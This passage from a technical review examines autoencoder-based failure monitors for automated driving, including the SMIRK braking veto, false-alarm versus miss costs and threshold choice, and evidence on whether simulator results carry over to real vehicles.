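The closest work from 2025 and 2026 uses other kinds of monitor. The closed loop described in *EvoEye* uses the monitor to choose new training scenarios, not to steer or brake the car. *AutoAgent0* (2026) does intervene while a simulated car is driving, using a model that interprets images and language. It improved several end-to-end driving models on two benchmarks and could recover from situations that cautious interventions alone could not resolve. For example, a car that has stopped in front of an obstacle may still need a way round it. On one benchmark, the interventions made the ride less comfortable and less efficient. Recovery decisions also took on the order of seconds, which could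 use up most of a three-second warning.

### An alarm that stops the car from braking

SMIRK, an experimental emergency braking system for pedestrians, uses the autoencoder's alarm to prevent braking rather than trigger it. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues tested it in Pro-SiVIC, a commercial driving simulator (*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, 2022). When the radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, an autoencoder trained on pedestrians tries to reconstruct that part of the image. If the reconstruction error is high, SMIRK rejects the detection and the car doesn't brake.

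The veto is meant to prevent "ghost braking", in which the car stops for something that is not a pedestrian, such as a traffic cone. Borg and colleagues first gave the autoencoder the whole image, but a strange object changed the reconstruction error too little, so they cropped the image to the detected figure. Because the autoencoder still couldn't reliably tell cylinders from pedestrians at close range, they switched the veto off within 10 metres.

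On images set aside for the final check, the veto had these effects:

| | Without the veto | With the veto |
|---|---|---|
| False detections within 80 m | 330 | 23 |
| Missed pedestrians within 80 m | 210 | 2,972 |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | 165 | 2,927 |

The veto removed 307 false detections but added 2,762 misses, or nine misses for every false detection removed (our arithmetic). All the additional misses were within 50 metres, where there is least time to brake. This ratio understates the harm, because about half of the original false detections were real children whom the network had outlined inaccurately, and braking for them would have been right.

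By our calculation, 92% of the additional misses were images of one figure, a male construction worker. The training images showed men and women in casual or business clothes, but no construction workers. The autoencoder correctly flagged him as unfamiliar, but the car still needed to brake for him. On an earlier test set with different pedestrians, the veto had added only 20 misses, so the harm depended heavily on who crossed the road.

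Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK still met its requirements, but its compliance with one requirement is doubtful. As written, that requirement allows repeated misses in at most 1% of five-image sequences, but the results table applies a limit of 3%. The measured rate was 2.3% with the veto and 0.13% without it.

The driving tests went better than the image tests. SMIRK braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios, including four with the construction worker, and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. SMIRK didn't brake needlessly in any of the 13 scenarios with cones, spheres and other shapes. There were no driving tests without the veto, so nobody knows how many needless stops the veto prevented.

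Once the autoencoder rejects an object, SMIRK ignores that object for the rest of the scenario, so a single bad reconstruction of a pedestrian could prevent the car from braking. A longer series of tests might have exposed this problem.

### Is a false alarm cheaper than a miss?

The prediction studies mostly assume that missing a failure is worse than raising a false alarm. Grewal and colleagues, for example, use the F3 score, which gives one missed failure the same weight as nine false alarms.

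The SMIRK project came to nearly the opposite view. According to *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021), a hazard workshop concluded that needless braking was the main danger, ahead of missed pedestrians. A driver can still brake if SMIRK misses a pedestrian, but can't undo an emergency stop in time to avoid being hit from behind. In 2022, Borg and colleagues rated a missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard but needless braking as much harder for the driver to control. These are expert judgements, not crash statistics, and they assume an attentive driver, without whom a missed pedestrian is much more dangerous.

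In *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems*, Yuhas and Easwaran (2023) used recorded CARLA images with artificial rain to evaluate a system that braked if either an object detector or a novelty detector raised an alarm. They scored the system by multiplying the probability of each error by its severity and adding the results, assuming that a missed hazard is three times as severe as needless braking. Adding the novelty detector reduced the score from 0.63 to 0.21. They call this a 42.3% reduction, but that is the difference between the scores. The relative reduction is 67% (our arithmetic).

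By our calculation, the combined system would still have the lower score if needless braking were considered as severe as a missed emergency stop. But the test counted every image with a vehicle or pedestrian as a reason for an emergency stop, and such images are far more common than real emergencies. Most of the remaining risk came from needless braking, which must therefore have occurred on more than 10% of images. On a road with few emergencies, the novelty detector would have few misses to prevent and could easily make the system worse.

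Milder responses have drawbacks too. *Modeling Drivers' Risk Perception via Attention to Improve Driving Assistance* (2024) warns that redundant collision warnings can desensitise drivers, which would make them slower to heed a correct one. Handing control back to the driver can also be risky. Tesla users in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023) described the system switching itself off because it had wrongly classified them as not supervising it. One said this could cause an accident if the driver really wasn't paying attention.

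### Choosing a threshold for each action

Let *p* be the chance that a failure will follow an alarm and *q* the chance that the intervention prevents it. Acting is worthwhile on average if

$$p\,q\,C_{\text{miss}} > (1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$$

where *C*<sub>miss</sub> is the cost of the failure and *C*<sub>false</sub> the cost of a needless intervention. If a failure costs nine times as much and the intervention always works, *p* has to exceed 10%. If the costs are equal, it has to exceed 50%.

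SelfOracle's bad-weather results show how this affects the choice of threshold. Moving from the 1% to the 5% setting caught 111 more failures and added 408 false alarms, or 3.7 for each extra failure caught. The next table gives our calculation of each setting's net benefit, measured in false interventions, if every correct alarm prevents a failure.

| Cost of a failure relative to a false intervention | Net benefit, 1% setting | Net benefit, 5% setting | Best choice |
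|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | −325 | −622 | Don't act |
| 3 times | 263 | 188 | 1% setting |
| 9 times | 2,027 | 2,618 | 5% setting |

If only half of the interventions worked, neither setting would be worthwhile at a ratio of three.

Real cars fail far less often than these simulated ones. At one failure in 1,000 hours, by our earlier estimate, only about one alarm in 4,300 would be true at the 1% setting. For acting on the alarms to be worthwhile, a crash would have to do about 4,300 times as much harm as a false intervention. Slowing slightly on an empty road might meet that condition, but emergency braking in traffic probably would not. If one needless stop in 1,000 caused a rear-end collision, braking at every alarm would cause about four crashes for each one it prevented, by our arithmetic.

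A graded response like DeepGuard's is therefore the right approach, with a low threshold for slowing down and a much higher one for an emergency stop. The DeepGuard paper doesn't report how often a failure follows each level of reconstruction error or how often each action prevents one, and both figures are needed to set the thresholds well.

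## Do the simulator findings carry over to real vehicles?

There is little evidence that the simulator findings carry over to real vehicles. Researchers have measured reconstruction error on real vehicles since 1992, but on full-size ones they compared it with steering error or changes of scene, not with crashes. The closest comparisons between simulation and reality used toy-sized cars, and those comparisons didn't use an autoencoder as a monitor.

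The trained autoencoder, its alarm threshold, and the link between high reconstruction error and a coming failure would all have to carry over. Engineers can train a new autoencoder on real driving and fit a new threshold to its errors. Re-establishing that high error predicts failure is harder, because this depends on which conditions make a particular car fail, and ordinary driving contains no failures to learn from.

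An autoencoder trained in a simulator would probably be useless on a real road, because its training images would not include real asphalt, traffic or shadows. Even a careful simulated copy of a real scene produces different camera images. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) covered a simulated floor with high-resolution photographs of the real one and compared the two camera views from matching positions. The simulated views scored 0.21 to 0.23 for structural similarity to the real ones, where identical images score 1.

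### A threshold fitted to simulated images

The autoencoder might be able to handle real images but rebuild them all less accurately because they contain more detail. In the worked example from Stocco, Calzana and colleagues, the Gamma curve gave a mean error of 0.038 and a 1% threshold of 0.065. We calculated how many ordinary frames would exceed that threshold if all the errors grew by the same factor.

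| Ordinary errors on real images | Mean error | Ordinary frames above the old threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in the simulator | 0.038 | 1% |
| 25% higher | 0.048 | 9% |
| 50% higher | 0.057 | 28% |
| Twice as high | 0.077 | 70% |

SelfOracle averages the error over several frames, which would make the last case worse. The average error in ordinary driving would exceed the threshold, so the alarm would be on almost all the time.

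Reconstruction errors could also fall, for instance on a plain motorway under a grey sky. If they halved, a scene would need an error of 3.4 times the mean for ordinary driving to trigger the alarm, instead of 1.7 times (our arithmetic). The monitor would raise fewer alarms, which might look like an improvement, but it would miss more failures.

Recalibration corrects for a uniform change in the scale of the reconstruction errors. An engineer records ordinary drives in the real car, computes the errors and refits the curve. If every error doubles, in both safe and dangerous scenes, doubling the threshold to 0.130 produces the same alarms as before.

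Real driving is also more varied than laps of a simulated track, and recalibration can't change that. In the worked example, if the mean error stayed at 0.038 but the spread doubled, the 1% threshold would rise from 0.065 to about 0.098 (our arithmetic). A dangerous scene with an error of 0.08 would then no longer trigger the alarm. Even the much smaller rise from the 5% threshold to the 1% threshold, which is 0.056 to 0.065 in the worked example, made the detector miss 111 more of the 526 failures in the first Udacity experiment. Separate thresholds for motorways, city streets and night driving would reduce the spread, but the car would need a reliable way to tell which one applies.

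The new threshold controls the false alarm rate only in conditions like those of the calibration drives. Those drives contain no failures, so they can't be used to measure recall. The threshold also can't help detect dangerous scenes that look ordinary.

### A small car and its simulated twin

In *Mind the Gap!* (2021), Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella ran the same tests on a Donkey Car, a one-sixteenth-scale radio-controlled car, and on a simulated copy. They didn't use an autoencoder, but they studied whether driving models fail in the same conditions in both settings, which matters for any monitor validated only in simulation.

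The real car drove round an 11-metre indoor track at up to 3.1 mph. The researchers copied the track's shape and colours into the simulator and matched the simulated camera to the real one. They trained DAVE-2, Epoch and Chauffeur once on 30 real laps and once on 30 simulated laps. All six models could drive 50 laps without leaving the track.

The researchers then altered the camera images during the drive with 19 digital effects, such as blur, fog and changes in brightness, each at five strengths. They compared 285 pairs of one-lap runs, one real and one simulated, and scored each run from 0 to 15 according to how badly and how early the car left the track. The real and simulated scores matched in 58% of pairs. The real car did worse in 27% and the simulated one in 15%.

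In the next table, we add up the published counts for the three driving models. A severe failure is one in which the car left the track and didn't return.

| Type of effect | Pairs | Failed in simulation | Failed in reality | Severe in simulation | Severe in reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 45 | 43 | 39 | 41 |
| Blur | 75 | 54 | 62 | 36 | 57 |
| Weather | 60 | 56 | 53 | 50 | 49 |
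| Brightness, contrast and saturation | 45 | 27 | 38 | 21 | 36 |
| Reduced resolution | 45 | 15 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| All | 285 | 197 | 206 | 152 | 191 |

The total number of failures hardly changed, but severe failures rose by a quarter, almost entirely because of blur and changes in light.

The close match for weather is relevant to SelfOracle, whose failures also came from bad weather, but it is limited evidence about real roads. The rain and snow were filters over the camera image in both settings, and the real car drove in a dry room. The match shows that driving models react similarly to similar filters, not that simulated rain looks like real rain. The filters were also so strong that around nine runs in ten failed in both settings, which left little room for the results to differ.

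The results for light are more worrying for the use of a monitor. The same filters at the same strengths caused 27 failures in simulation and 38 in reality. If an autoencoder's error had risen equally in both settings, the same alarm would have corresponded to a 60% chance of failure in simulation and an 84% chance in reality (our arithmetic).

Some of the disagreement may be due to chance. The researchers ran each condition only once per setting, so it is unknown how often two runs of the real car would have agreed with each other.

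Stocco and colleagues also tried adversarial attacks, in which a pattern computed from the training images pushes the steering to one side. In 36 pairs of simulated and real runs, the real car never did worse than the simulated one, and in 16 it did better. Chauffeur failed in 8 of its 12 simulated runs and none of its 12 real ones. They suggest that the noise in real images weakens an attack that works on clean simulated ones.

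### A score can shift and still rank

The Donkey Car study includes one monitoring score, dropout uncertainty. In ordinary driving, it was higher on the real car than in the simulator for all three models, though the difference was negligible for DAVE-2, small for Chauffeur and large for Epoch. A threshold set in the simulator would therefore have raised extra false alarms on the real car for at least some models, even though the models used there were trained on real laps. Reconstruction error may well be higher on the real car too.

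The uncertainty score was still useful for comparing one test with another. The real car failed in 25 of the 86 conditions that the simulated cars survived. It failed in half of the 42 conditions where uncertainty in simulation was above the median, but in only four of the 44 below it.

Skipping the low-uncertainty tests missed four of the 21 severe failures, or 19% (our arithmetic). Stocco and colleagues report this as 5% of severe failures, but four is 5% of all 86 conditions. Skipping these tests halves the testing time, which may still justify missing a fifth of the severe failures when choosing tests. It would be a poor trade-off for a car on the road, where an uncertainty score averaged over a whole lap would also give no warning time.

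### One driving model in real and simulated rooms

The 2021 comparison used different networks for the real and simulated cars. In 2025, Lambertenghi and colleagues trained one DAVE-2 model on real images from a Donkey Car and tested it in both settings. They also tested a modular system, which finds obstacles with lidar and plans a path around them.

The experiments also included two setups between full simulation and full reality. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a real car drives round an empty track while its driving system receives simulated images. In mixed reality, the system receives real images with virtual objects drawn into them. A motion-capture system tracks the car so that the simulated view matches its movements.

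All the systems completed an easy course with two obstacles on straight stretches. The table gives the number of failed runs in the harder tests.

| Test | Driving system | Simulation | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality | Reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles on and just after a bend | DAVE-2 (camera) | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Obstacles on and just after a bend | Modular (lidar) | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
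| A different room and track | DAVE-2 (camera) | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| A different room and track | Modular (lidar) | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

For the camera-based model, simulation wrongly predicted the real outcome in every run of both harder tests. It predicted failures on a course that the real car completed and success in a room where the real car failed. There were few runs, and repeated runs on one course are not independent, but a complete reversal is hard to attribute to chance.

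The novelty of the images alone could not have separated the runs that failed in this experiment from those that didn't. An autoencoder trained on the same real images would presumably have had a high reconstruction loss on every simulated image. Yet DAVE-2 completed the easy course in all five simulated runs and the different room in all three. It failed on the harder obstacle course, where the images were equally unfamiliar.

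Differences in perception also explain the modular system's results. When the researchers gave its planner the obstacles' exact positions, all eight real runs and all eight simulated runs succeeded.

The real and simulated cars also moved differently. Given the same steering commands, the real car turned left with an average radius of 1.79 metres and the simulated one with a radius of 0.98 metres. Two cars that start a bend with the same bad command may therefore leave the road at different moments, so a lead time of three seconds in the simulator may be longer or shorter in reality.

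Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that SelfOracle, ThirdEye and the monitors in the 2024 uncertainty study were all tested only in simulators, and they suggest using mixed reality to provoke crashes under controlled conditions. Mixed reality would suit an autoencoder because most of each image stays real. But a virtual object inserted into the image may have unnatural edges or lighting, and a monitor could react to those rather than to the danger. To check for this, the researchers would also need to insert harmless virtual objects.

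### What monitors on real vehicles have measured

The real-vehicle studies used different yardsticks, and only one of those in the table counted crashes.

| Study | Vehicle | What the researchers compared with the monitor's score |
|---|---|---|
| Pomerleau, 1992 | Navlab, a full-size test vehicle | The gap between the network's steering and a person's |
| Richter and Roy, 2017 | A camera-guided robot | Familiar and unfamiliar surroundings |
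| Amini and colleagues, 2018 | A full-size Toyota Prius | Day, night and faulty camera images |
| McAllister and colleagues, 2018 | A remote-control car | Crashes |

The most relevant modern test used a Prius. In *Variational Autoencoder for End-to-End Control of Autonomous Driving*, Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2018) recorded about four hours of human driving around Boston. They trained a VAE that compressed each input into 25 numbers, one of which also had to match the curvature of the driver's path. The same network could therefore steer and reconstruct its input, much as Pomerleau's did.

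Their novelty score differs from SelfOracle's. The VAE rebuilds each image 20 times from slightly different codes, and the score compares the error at each pixel *p* with how much the 20 versions vary there:

$$D(x,\hat x)=\left\langle\frac{\left|x^{(p)}-\mathbb{E}\left[\hat x^{(p)}\right]\right|}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}\left[\hat x^{(p)}\right]}}\right\rangle$$

The angle brackets mean the average over all pixels. An error of a given size counts for less where the VAE's uncertainty about its reconstruction is higher. This makes sense on real roads, which are full of harmless detail that a small code can't store. But the uncertainty was also high around nearby vehicles, so the score gives less weight to errors where a collision might begin.

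Amini and colleagues trained the network on daytime driving and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the training scores. It then flagged 97% of night-time frames and every frame from a camera with a faulty white balance. Detecting a faulty camera is useful in itself, but the night result only tests whether the network recognises darkness as novel. A person was driving, and the frames were chosen because the car was stable in its lane, so every night-time flag would have been a false alarm if treated as a warning of danger.

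The threshold would also be too low for a real car. It is set so that 5% of the daytime training frames exceed it, which at 30 frames a second is 90 frames a minute (our arithmetic). The paper reports no alarm rate for new daytime drives.

In the same study, the images with the worst steering predictions had about 18 times the average uncertainty of those with the best (our arithmetic). Most of the worst predictions were for views with the car at a steep angle to the road, which were rare in the training data. This supports a link between unfamiliar views and bad steering on a real vehicle, but the comparison covers only the best and worst predictions, and the network's predictions did not steer the car.

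McAllister and colleagues looked at crashes, and on their small car, requesting help based on a VAE's likelihood score did worse than requesting it at random. Neither full-size study, Pomerleau's or Amini's, measured the time between an alarm and a failure, so they offer no figures to compare with the three and six seconds from Udacity.

### More realistic images and more simulators

Since 2021, researchers have tried to narrow the gap between simulation and reality without putting a car at risk. One approach is image translation, in which a network redraws simulated images in the style of real ones. Stocco and colleagues used this to locate their real Donkey Car on the track. They translated simulated images taken at known positions, then trained a second network to estimate the car's position from the translated images. On real images, the second network's average error was 2.3 cm, about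 4% of the track's width, so the translated images had kept the shape of the road.

Translation is riskier for testing an autoencoder. The translator learns to produce images that resemble ordinary real driving, so it may remove the unusual features that should trigger the alarm. It may also add flaws that cause false alarms. A useful test would compare reconstruction errors on translated images of rain with errors on real ones.

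Another approach is to run the same test in several simulators and trust the results on which they agree. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) discusses two examples: "digital siblings", which combines the predictions of different simulators, and MultiSim, which searches for failures across several of them. The developers of digital siblings checked its predictions against a simulated twin of a small car, so their reference was also a simulation. The review notes that agreement between simulators doesn't establish agreement with reality. If they all leave out glare from a wet road, for example, they can all give the same wrong result.

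The review covers 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality, including 76 that used full-size vehicles. Its categories of tested system do not include failure monitors. Most of the studies compare simulated sensors, traffic or driving behaviour with real ones. Researchers would also have to check whether a monitor's alarms precede the same failures in simulation and on the road.

### A collision detector on dashcam video

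A recent detector trained on labelled crashes gives some idea of how hard it is to detect collisions in real video. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues, 2026) describes a video network trained on thousands of real accident and driving clips with written descriptions, then tested on Real-Collide, a set of 500 collision clips and 500 ordinary ones from dashcams.

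The detector reached an AUC-ROC of 0.766. From the published accuracy and F1 score, we estimate that it flagged about 65% of the collision clips and about 20% of the ordinary ones. SelfOracle's 0.92 in Udacity is much higher, but it came from repeated laps of three tracks, where rain or darkness changed the whole image.

The dashcam test was easier than prediction in one respect, because the detector gave each clip a single score and could use footage of the collision itself. Koran and colleagues report no lead times. The mix of video sources may also have helped, because clips filmed from truck cabins appear only among the collisions. A detector that reacted to an unusual camera position would therefore perform somewhat better on this test, and one that scores novelty would be especially likely to benefit.

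The researchers trained a separate version for CARLA, which scored 0.672 in a town it had not seen. When they left the main video network as it was, pretrained on real footage, and trained only the small parts added to it, the score was 0.522, hardly better than guessing. The network therefore failed to transfer from real video to simulation, even with labelled simulated crashes to train the final layers. The researchers didn't test the CARLA version on real video, but transfer from simulation to real video is what matters for SelfOracle.

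### Why road tests are slow to give an answer

Failures in real cars are too rare to test the monitor just by installing it and waiting. At one failure per 1,000 hours, matching the 526 scored failures of the first Udacity experiment would take 526,000 hours, or one car driving non-stop for 60 years. Even estimating a recall of about 77% to within ten percentage points would take about 70 failures and 70,000 hours (our arithmetic). A software update could also change how the car fails and make some of that evidence outdated.

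Researchers can't speed this up by sending cars into heavy rain among other road users until the cars crash. On a closed track they can use soft obstacles and low speeds, and a few studies in the 2026 review used chambers that produce artificial rain, fog or spray. Researchers could use such a chamber to measure how much physical rain raises the reconstruction error, but not to find out whether the car would have left the road at the next bend.

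Safety drivers make failures even harder to count. If an automated car drifts towards the verge and the driver takes the wheel, the recording doesn't show whether the car would have recovered by itself or gone off the road. Researchers who ignore takeovers discard many of the most dangerous moments, but counting every takeover as a failure overstates the car's failures if the driver is nervous.

Alarms can also make the monitor look more accurate than it is. A driver who hears an alarm is more likely to take over, and if takeovers count as failures, the alarm is then counted as correct. Running the monitor silently would avoid this, though drivers would still intervene for their own reasons. Researchers could replay each takeover in a simulator to estimate what the car would have done next, but the estimate would depend on how well the simulator matches the road.
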